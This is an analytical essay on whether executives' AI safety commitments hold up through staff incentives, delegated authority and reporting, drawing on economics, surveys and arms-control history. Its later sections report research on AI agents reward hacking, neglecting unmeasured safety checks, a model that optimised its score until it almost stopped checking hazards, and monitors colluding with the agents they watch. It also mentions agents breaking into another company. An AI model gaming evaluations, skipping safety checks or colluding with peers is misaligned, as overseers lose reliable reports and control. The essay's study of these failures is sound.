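# Whether leaders' safety promises survive inside the organisations that must carry them out

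## What a safety commitment is and who has to carry it out

An executive commitment is a promise by an organisation's leaders to take a safety measure or observe a limit, which other people must carry out. Heads of AI companies make such promises about testing and releasing models, and heads of government make them about weapons. In an AI company the work falls mostly to technical staff (researchers, engineers and their direct managers), who have their own schedules and ambitions. Whether the promises last matters a good deal in AI because much of the law on the most capable models grew out of policies that companies first wrote for themselves.

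A safety promise depends on many people besides the leader who makes it. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company announces that the company will test every new model for four weeks before release, and will hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A manager has to find four weeks in a launch schedule that had no room for them. The training team has to hand over the model it means to release, not an earlier version that it keeps improving during the tests. The evaluation team, which measures what the model can do, needs skill and effort to draw out dangerous behaviour. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), warns that testers who make no dedicated effort to draw out a model's capabilities may significantly underestimate them. A model that refuses dangerous requests can look harmless until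 somebody finds a prompt that gets round the refusal.

Someone then has to decide whether a score just under the threshold is a pass. Senior managers have to decide whether to release the model, perhaps in the same week that a rival releases its own. Someone also writes a page or two telling the board, whose members have seen none of the tests, that the company kept its promise.

The promise can fail even if nobody in that chain lies or disobeys. If the training team delivers the final model in week three, the company can truthfully announce that it tested for four weeks, even though it tested the final model for only part of that time.

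Real chains look much like this one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model the policy covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests. A second report covers the safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, top leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Warnings can move through this process quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month, according to The Free Press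 Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Companies differ in how they report safety risks to their leaders, sometimes in ways that should worry a board. According to METR's comparison of company policies, when a model crosses a threshold at Amazon, the evaluation team reports it to the senior vice president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. One of the first people told is therefore the executive whose launch the finding delays. At Naver, a Korean internet company, a working group decides which risks to raise with the board.

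### Frameworks, system cards and oversight bodies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its safety framework is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, two months after several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eleven others followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

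The frameworks differ more than their shared name suggests. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, but the measures range from regular reports to a board, at the coding company Magic, to "designating risk owners" at xAI.

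Some safety commitments are no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and it keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Readers of either document therefore have to distinguish the promises a regulator could enforce from those that depend on the company keeping its word.

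AI developers report on their own safety in three kinds of document. A system card is the safety report published with a model. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its publicly released models and must explain whether and why the company believes their benefits justify their risks. A safety case is more demanding. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a stated activity is safe enough to go ahead. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" for the company's own training runs.

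An oversight body is anyone with a right to know whether the organisation is keeping the commitment: a board committee, a regulator, a legislature, a treaty partner or an outside evaluator. It may also have a right to act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the company's board committee "supposedly" has what amounts to a power to approve or halt releases. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in November 2026.

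### What leaders promise

Promises of this sort come in four kinds, and they differ mostly in how an outsider could catch a breach.

Some safety commitments are promises of a result. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. What this requires in practice depends on who judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, objected that OpenAI had generally given no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

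A promise to follow a procedure is easier to check, but also easier to keep without achieving its purpose. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic's Risk Reports appear on time, but punctuality doesn't show that the reports are good. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows its own policy, but it limits that review to procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

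Leaders also promise resources, such as money, people and computing power. Anthropic promised to fund "significant" projects on unconventional ways of securing its systems, and in April 2026 it reported in its public log of policy changes that it had launched them (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can learn that a company has launched a project, but it is much harder for them to find out the project's budget two years later.

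The last kind of commitment is a promise not to do something, usually a limit on weapons or uses. For example, a government pledges to make no biological weapons, or OpenAI pledges to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. Checking such a promise means establishing that the prohibited activity has not happened, possibly in places the checker does not know about.

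The invented chief executive's promise combines three kinds of commitment. Testing every model for four weeks is a procedure, and holding back a dangerous model is a limit. The promise also implies a commitment of resources, because somebody has to pay for the testers' time and the computing power they use.

Some published aims are not commitments. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public plan for safety work, sets goals against which the company says it will grade its progress. Anthropic explicitly says these goals are not "hard commitments", so missing one would not break a promise.

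### How a commitment fails

Sometimes staff do not carry out a safety commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. They still show how this kind of failure usually happens, with busy people missing a deadline or testing less thoroughly than the policy intended.

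Drift is the gradual weakening of a standard through exceptions that each looked reasonable. At the invented company, a small update gets two weeks of testing instead of four because it barely differs from the model before it. The company then treats a somewhat larger update as small too. Two years later, no model gets four weeks of testing, though nobody decided to abandon the requirement.

Leaders can also weaken a commitment themselves. They may give it too little money and too few people, or they may revise it. A revision is an open change by the leaders who made the promise, such as Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop promising that it would pause regardless of what its rivals do. Revision is not always a loss. After the missed deadline, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. Some readers will see a company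 learning from experience, and others will see it moving the deadline to where it could meet it. They can debate this because Anthropic published the change, whereas drift happens without an announcement.

All of this may be missing from the reports. Reporting distortion is the loss or alteration of bad news on its way from staff to leaders, or from leaders to an oversight body. In the invented company, the board receives a report that reads "no threshold crossed". An earlier draft included the fact that the testers had the final model for only nine days, but someone cut that sentence for length.

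From outside it can be hard to tell which of these has happened. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI announced the programme in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who observed that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Altman may have changed his mind, or the people who drew up the agreements may have intended something narrower all along.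 The public record does not show which, and each case would need a different remedy.

### The argument that commitments weaken

The case for expecting these failures runs as follows.

1. Leaders depend on technical staff to keep the promise.
2. Staff earn their pay, promotion and standing for other things.
3. Leaders and oversight bodies learn what staff do mainly from staff.
4. Leaders' own incentives change after they promise.

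Therefore a commitment without supporting institutions weakens over time.

Leaders almost certainly depend on staff to keep any promise that calls for skilled work. This is less certain when the promise requires an order to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. A leader can do that with a single decision, although somebody still has to supply the reason. Leaders would not depend on staff for promises they can keep alone, or for promises that a technical control keeps for them, such as a lock on the release system that opens only after the tests have run and that staff cannot bypass.

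The companies have given some testimony about rewards. Anthropic concedes that safety work sometimes demands "sacrifices" from several teams and can conflict with the company's short-term competitive and commercial needs. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, explaining that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements. California's attorney general goes further, alleging in a lawsuit an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. Neither company's remarks reveal how it actually pays and promotes people. If incentives diverge, so that what the commitment requires of people differs from what brings them pay,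 promotion or esteem, the difference has to show up in those decisions. The premise that incentives diverge would fail at a company where evaluators rose by delaying launches, or where staff defended the promise to their own detriment while leaders wavered.

Anthropic's written procedures show how overseers depend on staff. Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it before it goes to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. (The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks.) Anthropic also undertakes to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An oversight body that got an accurate picture by a route its subjects did not control,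 such as automatic logs or inspectors with free access, would be evidence against the premise that overseers depend on staff. Even if the premise is true, the dependence would be harmless if staff faithfully reported bad news that hurt them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for competition in their promises. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic declines to commit unconditionally to the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry. These clauses show that leaders foresee pressure, but not that they will give in to it. Pressure also does not always weaken safety. OpenAI tightened its rules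 after the events of July 2026, and it now reports that the new requirements slow its releases. For the argument to hold, leaders' incentives must turn against their promises more often than in their favour. A series of leaders who kept their promises at a competitive disadvantage while rivals pressed ahead would be strong evidence against that claim.

Dependence on staff, rewards for other work and second-hand information would together produce agency loss, the gap between what a leader ordered and what people did, from the first day. They do not explain why that gap should grow. For it to grow, exceptions have to pile up, the people who remember the reason for the rule have to leave, or leaders have to lose interest. Any of these might not happen in a particular organisation.

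"Supporting institutions" are arrangements that do not depend on the goodwill of the people who made the promise, such as a law with penalties, an inspector with a right of entry, a budget that leaders cannot quietly cut, or protection for staff who report a breach. A fair test has to identify them before anyone knows whether the promise survived. Otherwise a defender of the argument could find some institution behind every promise that did, and the argument could never be proved wrong. It would be wrong if promises with none of these supports regularly survived for years while the people carrying them out had good reasons to neglect them.

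## Why technical staff may not want what their leaders promised

If staff earn their pay, promotion and standing for things other than keeping the promise, their leaders face what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent, who has different goals and whose effort the principal cannot fully see. The chief executive who promises four weeks of testing is a principal, and the engineer who runs the tests is an agent. (An agent in this sense is different from an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) The problem arises only when goals differ and effort is hidden, because an engineer who shared the chief executive's goals could safely work unobserved, and a chief executive who saw everything could reward the right work. Leaders often hire people for skills they lack themselves, which, as Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents*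 (2025), leaves them badly placed to check the result.

### When one task is easier to measure than another

In the simplest models, the worker has a single task, so a bigger bonus only increases effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, where a bonus also affects how the worker divides attention among them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drill what the tests contain and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests miss. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

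In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at some personal cost. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on each measure. In a simple version with two tasks, the job is worth this much to the worker:

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + b − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²)

The t's are effort on the two tasks, the a's are the bonus rates, b is the fixed wage and C is the cost of the effort. The last term is the worker's loss from uncertainty, where r is how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the noise in each measure. The worker adds effort to a task until the bonus for a little more would only just make up for the extra effort. Noise matters to the employer, who has to compensate the worker for pay that depends partly on luck.

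Now suppose the employer cannot measure the second task at all, and workers do some of it anyway. The best bonus for the measured task is then:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer. The subscripted C terms describe how quickly effort on one task makes further effort on either task harder for the worker. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work, so the numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If an extra hour of benchmark work is worth $100 to a company but displaces half an hour of safety work, also worth $100 an hour, the best bonus is $50 for a worker who doesn't mind risk. If safety work is worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is zero. The denominator shrinks the bonus further when the measure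 is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where paying no bonus is best, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. In this case, the unmeasured task is essential, so the rest of the work is worthless without it, and an hour on either task is the same to the worker. Any bonus on the measured task then leads the worker to spend every hour on it. Under a flat wage, someone who enjoys a certain amount of work will do that amount and has no reason to resist instructions about how to divide it.

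These results rest on assumptions, some of which fit an AI company better than others. The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance and that the worker decides once how to split the effort. In earlier work, the same economists showed that these two simplifications together lead to the same contract as when the worker adjusts effort continuously. The model also assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve and that the employer is indifferent to risk. The economists thought it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, whereas AI staff also hold shares that pay out over several years and whose value depends on everybody's work.

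The most important assumption for safety is that the tasks compete, which isn't always true. An engineer who gets better at drawing out a model's abilities can use that skill both to raise a benchmark score and to find out whether the model can help somebody build a weapon. When one kind of work makes the other easier, the formula changes sign, and rewarding benchmark work also increases safety work. Waiting four weeks before a launch does not complement benchmark work in this way.

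### Ten hours and two kinds of work

A hypothetical engineer has ten hours to divide between benchmark work and safety work. She earns $100 for each hour of visible benchmark work, which raises a model's score on the public tests that people use to compare models. She also earns $100 for an hour of safety work, but only if her manager notices it, which happens one time in five, so she earns $20 on average. If she spends all ten hours on benchmarks, she earns $1,000. Moving one hour to safety cuts her expected total to $920. If she cares only about money, she will spend all ten hours on benchmarks.

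Raising the reward for a noticed safety hour to $200, $300 or $400 doesn't change how the engineer spends her time, because a one-in-five chance of $400 is worth $80 on average, less than the $100 bonus for an hour of benchmark work. A company that tried a modest safety bonus and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that its engineers don't respond to incentives. At $500 the two kinds of work pay the same on average, and she would be content to split her time however her manager asked. Above $500 she would stop working on benchmarks altogether, since the example assumes that the tenth hour of a task is as rewarding as the first. The company could also equalise average pay by keeping the safety reward at $100 and cutting the benchmark bonus to $20, or by raising the safety reward to $200 and having the manager notice half of the safety hours.

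Risk aversion makes the large, rare reward less attractive. At $500 an hour, an engineer who spent all ten hours on safety would have about an 11 percent chance of earning nothing, assuming that her manager notices each hour independently. Suppose she dislikes risk enough to swap a coin toss for $1,000 for a certain $380. With the kind of risk aversion that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, a noticed safety hour would have to pay her about $646 instead of $500. Cutting the benchmark bonus works almost as well as before, as it would have to fall to about $19 instead of $20. So a company with nervous engineers and poor sight of safety work does better to turn down the loud incentive than to hang a big prize on the quiet one. (If benchmark results are themselves a gamble, some of this advantage disappears.)

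Professional pride can have the same effect as money did in these cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow workers to enjoy work up to some limit, without specifying which task they enjoy. If the engineer gets $30 worth of satisfaction from each hour of safety work, the reward for a noticed hour needs to be only $350. At $80 of satisfaction, she needs no higher reward. But engineers can take pride in the other task just as easily. An engineer who gets $30 worth of satisfaction from each hour spent climbing a leaderboard needs $650 for a noticed safety hour.

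Leaders can also leave bonuses unchanged and redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two people are identical, and pay strong bonuses only to the first. A separate evaluation team on a flat salary fits this advice. They also treat rules as a substitute for bonuses where performance is hard to judge. OpenAI imposed a rule of this sort in August 2026 when it decided to hold up training runs until they met new requirements. Neither approach completely closes the gap between what staff want and what leaders promised, because an evaluation team still needs the training team to hand over the right model in time.

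### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

The engineer in the example only divides her own time, but staff also shape what their leaders decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Subordinates can have real authority without formal authority when they are better informed than their leaders. A chief executive can always overrule a subordinate, but an ill-informed one may do worse by overruling than by agreeing, and so rationally approves the proposal.

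Their model has a leader and a subordinate who look into several possible projects before the leader picks one or none. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and more effort makes learning more likely. If the leader learns, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate learns, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, as long as their interests overlap at all. Suppose a busy chief executive learns the facts behind one decision in ten, and her staff learn them for nine in ten. Although she has the formal right to decide every case, she decides only 10 percent herself, her staff effectively decide 81 percent, and in the remaining 9 percent nobody knows enough to propose anything.

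Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift control towards subordinates, including overloaded leaders, urgent decisions and several superiors who must agree before they can intervene. Release decisions at a frontier developer meet at least two of these. OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects a recommendation that rests on reports from below. On Astra, the company reached its conclusion the night before it went public.

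In the model, a leader and subordinate who both know nothing about a project choose to do nothing, because an unexamined project might be disastrous. This fits AI companies badly, because once a launch has a date, it goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The people best able to find one may be those whose work a stop would delay.

A leader who takes back control by investigating more will overrule staff more, and staff who expect that have less reason to investigate. Staff with real authority can also protect a promise. If the only people who understand a dangerous test result are evaluators who care about it, a chief executive eager to launch is in the same weak position as one eager to delay.

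### What frontier developers reward

Shares are the most visible incentive at the large AI companies. In 2026, OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to unnamed sources in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Earlier sales came to $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion, and $1.5 billion in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion, according to the June 2026 headline of Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*.

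Anthropic then went public. It planned to price its shares on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, as reported by Parekh (2026), in *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Nvidia. ARD #204*. On the day trading began, many employees stood to become millionaires, according to Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

Equity probably affects how staff feel about a pause or a launch more than how they divide a working day, so these sums don't show that staff will cut corners. An engineer with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 if a safety delay takes 1 percent off the company's value, which gives her a reason to dislike the delay. But it gives her little reason to spend this afternoon on benchmarks rather than safety work, because one engineer's afternoon hardly changes the company's value.

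Equity can also give staff a reason to be cautious. An accident that wiped out a fifth of the company's value would cost the same engineer $400,000 if she still held her shares. Regular chances to sell weaken that incentive, and a long lockup, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell, strengthens it. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that Anthropic considered longer lockups than usual and letting existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering itself. These two measures would have opposite effects on the incentive to be cautious.

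According to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident safety claims about its models, because listing before then could pressure it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. He had earlier leaned towards a September 2026 listing, while his chief financial officer preferred to wait until 2027, according to PitchBook, a research firm cited by Mint. If he is right about the pressure, it also affects staff, because they are investors too.

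Launch dates and benchmark rankings fit the multitask model better than equity does. Anyone can see whether a team shipped on time or topped a leaderboard, but to people not close to the work, a thorough search for dangerous abilities that finds nothing looks much like a careless one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much launch dates and rankings count towards promotion at frontier developers, so the claim that they dominate is an inference from how easy they are to measure.

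Staff also have motives besides money and rank. A researcher who has waited months to learn whether an idea works at full scale may resent a pause even if she loses no money by it. Another may want to find the flaw in a model's safeguards, and a hurried launch would get in her way. Some staff are more cautious than their leaders, as the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" suggests. Agency loss can then improve safety, as when an evaluator tests for longer than anyone asked. It can also undermine a leader's promise if cautious staff leave and the company replaces them with less cautious people.

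### What product managers report

There is little evidence from inside companies about how staff respond to a leader's commitment. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, the middle managers who decide much of what a software team builds and when it ships. They interviewed 25 managers in the United States who worked with generative AI, most of them in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs in several countries.

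Some interviewees described incentives that diverged from their leaders' promises. A manager whom the researchers call Jae could not get a wanted promotion without shipping a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Others said their targets were all about growth and speed. But people also failed to act for reasons that had little to do with pay. One trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. In the survey, 77 percent named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge, while 37 percent named a lack of incentives. For some broken promises, clearer instructions may therefore help more than better bonuses.

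Smith and colleagues asked people which of eight practices they had adopted, including protecting private data and attacking a system to find its weaknesses. About 80 percent reported at least one. Protecting data was the most common, at 47 percent, and attacking systems was the least common, at 14 percent. For each practice, they then ran a regression to test whether people who reported committed leaders, principles, policies or clear incentives were more likely to report it, controlling for firm size and industry.

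Leadership commitment was associated with every practice, with odds ratios from 1.94 to 4.42. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If 20 in 100 people without committed leaders audit their AI tools, their odds of doing so are 1 to 4. With committed leaders, the share would be about 33 in 100 at a ratio of 1.94 and about 52 at a ratio of 4.42. Smith and colleagues describe these ratios as increases in likelihood of 1.94 to 4.42 times, which overstates the effect for all but rare practices. The ratios ranged from 1.83 to 7.06 for principles and from 2.20 to 14.44 for policies, with the highest for deliberate attacks.

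The results for incentives were weaker. Incentives had a statistically significant link with six of the practices, but not with protecting data or building transparency, such as by documenting models and datasets. The researchers' explanation is that individuals can carry out these two practices on their own with few resources, whereas audits and bias tests need money, time and other people. This fits the multitask model, in which incentives matter most when tasks compete for time. Another possibility is that incentives did affect these two practices, but the survey of 303 people was too small to detect it.

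None of this shows that committed leaders cause safer work. The same person reported both the leaders' commitment and their own conduct, so someone who thinks well of their employer might exaggerate both. Conscientious people may also choose companies with committed leaders. Nobody watched the respondents at work, and the researchers warn that their recruitment of interviewees, partly through other interviewees, may have drawn in people already interested in the subject. Google funded the research. The larger problem for AI safety is that most participants did not work at frontier developers, and using a chatbot responsibly at a retailer is very different from delaying the launch of a frontier model. Only about a fifth of the survey respondents worked in information technology, while others worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, and fewer than half described themselves as product managers.

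Smith and colleagues also found a disagreement about who makes ethical decisions. In earlier research, engineers and ethicists treated product managers as the gatekeepers, but the managers saw themselves as maintaining standards set higher up and expected senior leaders to make the decisions. If those leaders are overloaded and approve whatever reaches them, like the leader Aghion and Tirole describe, nobody may be making the decisions.

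### AI agents on the staff

Developers now give part of the technical work to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and check results. A promise about testing may therefore depend on software as well as people, and the usual ways of aligning staff's incentives with their leaders' are hard to apply to software. Kolt observes that a share plan cannot motivate a system with no interest in money, and that giving the system such an interest would create the conflict that share plans are meant to solve. He adds that many failures of AI agents are due to a lack of competence. An agent that skips a safety test because it misunderstood the instruction needs better training or a narrower job.

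AI agents acquire something like incentives from the way developers train them. Training rewards outputs that score well on an evaluation, and reward hacking means getting the score without doing the job. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat it as a multitask problem. They assume that an AI agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on its developer's true aims. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

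Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two equally valuable parts of a task, such as working code and a careful security check, but the evaluation scores only the code. Suppose also that the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true aims, and that the quality of each part rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent should put five units into each part, but it puts eight into the code and two into the check. It still does some of the unmeasured work, unlike the engineer with her ten hours, because each further unit spent on code adds less than the one before.

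Wang and Huang argue that the gap widens as agents get more tools, because tools interact in pairs and pairs multiply much faster than tools. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to check and twenty give 210. A developer who writes five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of them with ten tools and 48 percent with twenty. This is a theorem about assumed behaviour, and it depends on each interaction needing its own check, when a good test of the finished work might cover many interactions at once.

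Experimental results are more mixed. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an AI model can either earn 0.35 points by answering an easy question, or forgo those points and pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. Uncovering the hazard earns the team one point, of which the model gets a share. If the fee is 0.10, a model that maximises only its own score should uncover the hazard only when its share exceeds 45 percent. Malenfant varied the fee and the share, and scripted the other agent so that its behaviour could not affect the result.

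OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private payoff almost exactly. It never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when its share was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 98 percent of the cases where paying cost it more than it gained, although it correctly identified which choice would earn it more. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. On this evidence, an AI agent may look after an unrewarded safety task better than the multitask model predicts.

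That generosity disappeared in a version of the game where both agents were AI models and had to find the hazards, warn each other and act on the warnings. Fable 5 looked for the hazard 56 percent of the time when looking was free and 6 percent of the time when the fee was 0.15. Its team never succeeded at any fee. Written instructions set the payoffs in both versions, so the results are weak evidence about habits that models pick up in training.

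In another experiment, which more closely resembled training, Malenfant had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise its score. Its team's success rate rose from 22 percent to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which it looked for the hazard fell from 51 percent to 0.3 percent. It had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, which was true in that set of games. The success rate fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A manager who watched only the original success rate would have concluded that the team had become perfectly safe, when it had almost stopped checking for hazards.

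An AI agent may also supervise other AI agents, which puts more steps between a leader's promise and the work. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that agency loss arises there too. The supervising agent does not see everything its subordinates have read, cannot interpret their internal parameters, and may see only part of their reasoning. Their case that the subordinates' goals also diverge is weaker, because it relies partly on simulations in which a model faces replacement. Adding AI agents as monitors might help, but monitors can share the faults of the agents they monitor or collude with them.

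A developer can retrain an AI agent, which gives leaders an advantage they lack with people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe bonuses as a workaround for employers who cannot rewrite a worker's aims, and note that managers who try to inspire their staff are attempting a mild version of that rewriting. A developer can try to rewrite an AI agent's aims directly, provided it can work out what it wants, convey that to the agent, and get the agent to act on it. But technical staff, not the chief executive, write the evaluations and choose what training rewards, and an engineer who spends all their time on benchmarks may well build an agent that does the same.

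## Arms limits that subordinates ignored, and limits that held

Governments that promise to give up a weapon depend on technical staff much as AI companies do, and some of those staff have spent their careers building the weapon. Many arms limits are also old enough that outsiders have learned what happened inside the governments involved, through sworn testimony, defectors and papers that officials never meant to publish.

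Suppose an inspector finds a poison in a government storeroom that the government had promised to destroy. The leaders may have lied and ordered staff to keep it. Staff may have kept it against the leaders' wishes. Or the order to destroy it may have been so vague that staff could honestly think it did not cover this poison. Finding the poison does not show which of these happened, but the remedies differ. Foreign pressure might persuade leaders to end cheating they ordered, but it would do less to stop staff whose work the leaders cannot see. Nobody can enforce a vague order until someone rewrites it.

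A leader can therefore break a promise that he meant to keep. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this involuntary defection, and contrasts it with voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a deal because he gains by breaking it. He describes diplomacy as a two-level game in which the leader bargains both with foreigners and with everyone at home whose support the deal needs. Suppose a president's generals will accept any limit of 150 warheads or more, while the foreign government will accept any limit up to 200. Both would accept a limit of 160. If the president signs a deal at 100 because he has misjudged his generals, he has promised something he may not be able to deliver.

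Putnam's idea of ratification covers more than a vote in a legislature. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with its lenders, he counts that as a failure to ratify. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that keeps a stock it has orders to destroy has refused to ratify. But the leader may never learn of the laboratory's refusal, whereas a lost vote is public. Leaders who cheat also have a good reason to claim that they couldn't make their subordinates comply, so a treaty partner can't simply take their word for it.

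Vague orders can also lead to violations. Chayes and Chayes, in *On compliance*, count ambiguous language among the ordinary reasons states depart from treaties without having decided to cheat. The same can happen inside an organisation, for example if an AI company bans weapons work without saying whether that includes choosing targets.

### The poison in the CIA's storeroom

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. On 14 February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. In May 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault in one of its buildings. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) records the Senate hearings that followed. A CIA official had told the committee that the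 shellfish toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed.

Nathan Gordon, a chemist who ran a small branch of the CIA's Technical Services Division, kept it. The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had held a stock of poisons and germs for the CIA for years. Two days after Nixon's order on toxins, Gordon drafted a memorandum offering the CIA's director a way to save the stock by moving it to a private laboratory. Gordon testified that his division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided not to send it. Gordon then told the Army that the CIA was ending the project and the Army could do as it liked with the stock.

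Some days later, by Gordon's account, someone at Fort Detrick telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted its 5 grams of shellfish toxin back before the Army listed the stock for destruction. Gordon consulted his project officer and a technical consultant, and they said yes. They put the containers in a freezer, kept no log and told nobody above them. The containers also held more than 5 grams of toxin that apparently belonged to the Army, which Gordon said he learned only in 1975.

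William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, gave the committee a less flattering order of events, based partly on what the retired branch chief had told the agency. In this version, the toxin was already at the CIA when the branch chief's superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the agency's materials. The branch chief passed on the instruction but left out the toxin. That omission is harder to explain as a misunderstanding than a telephone offer that arrived after the project had closed.

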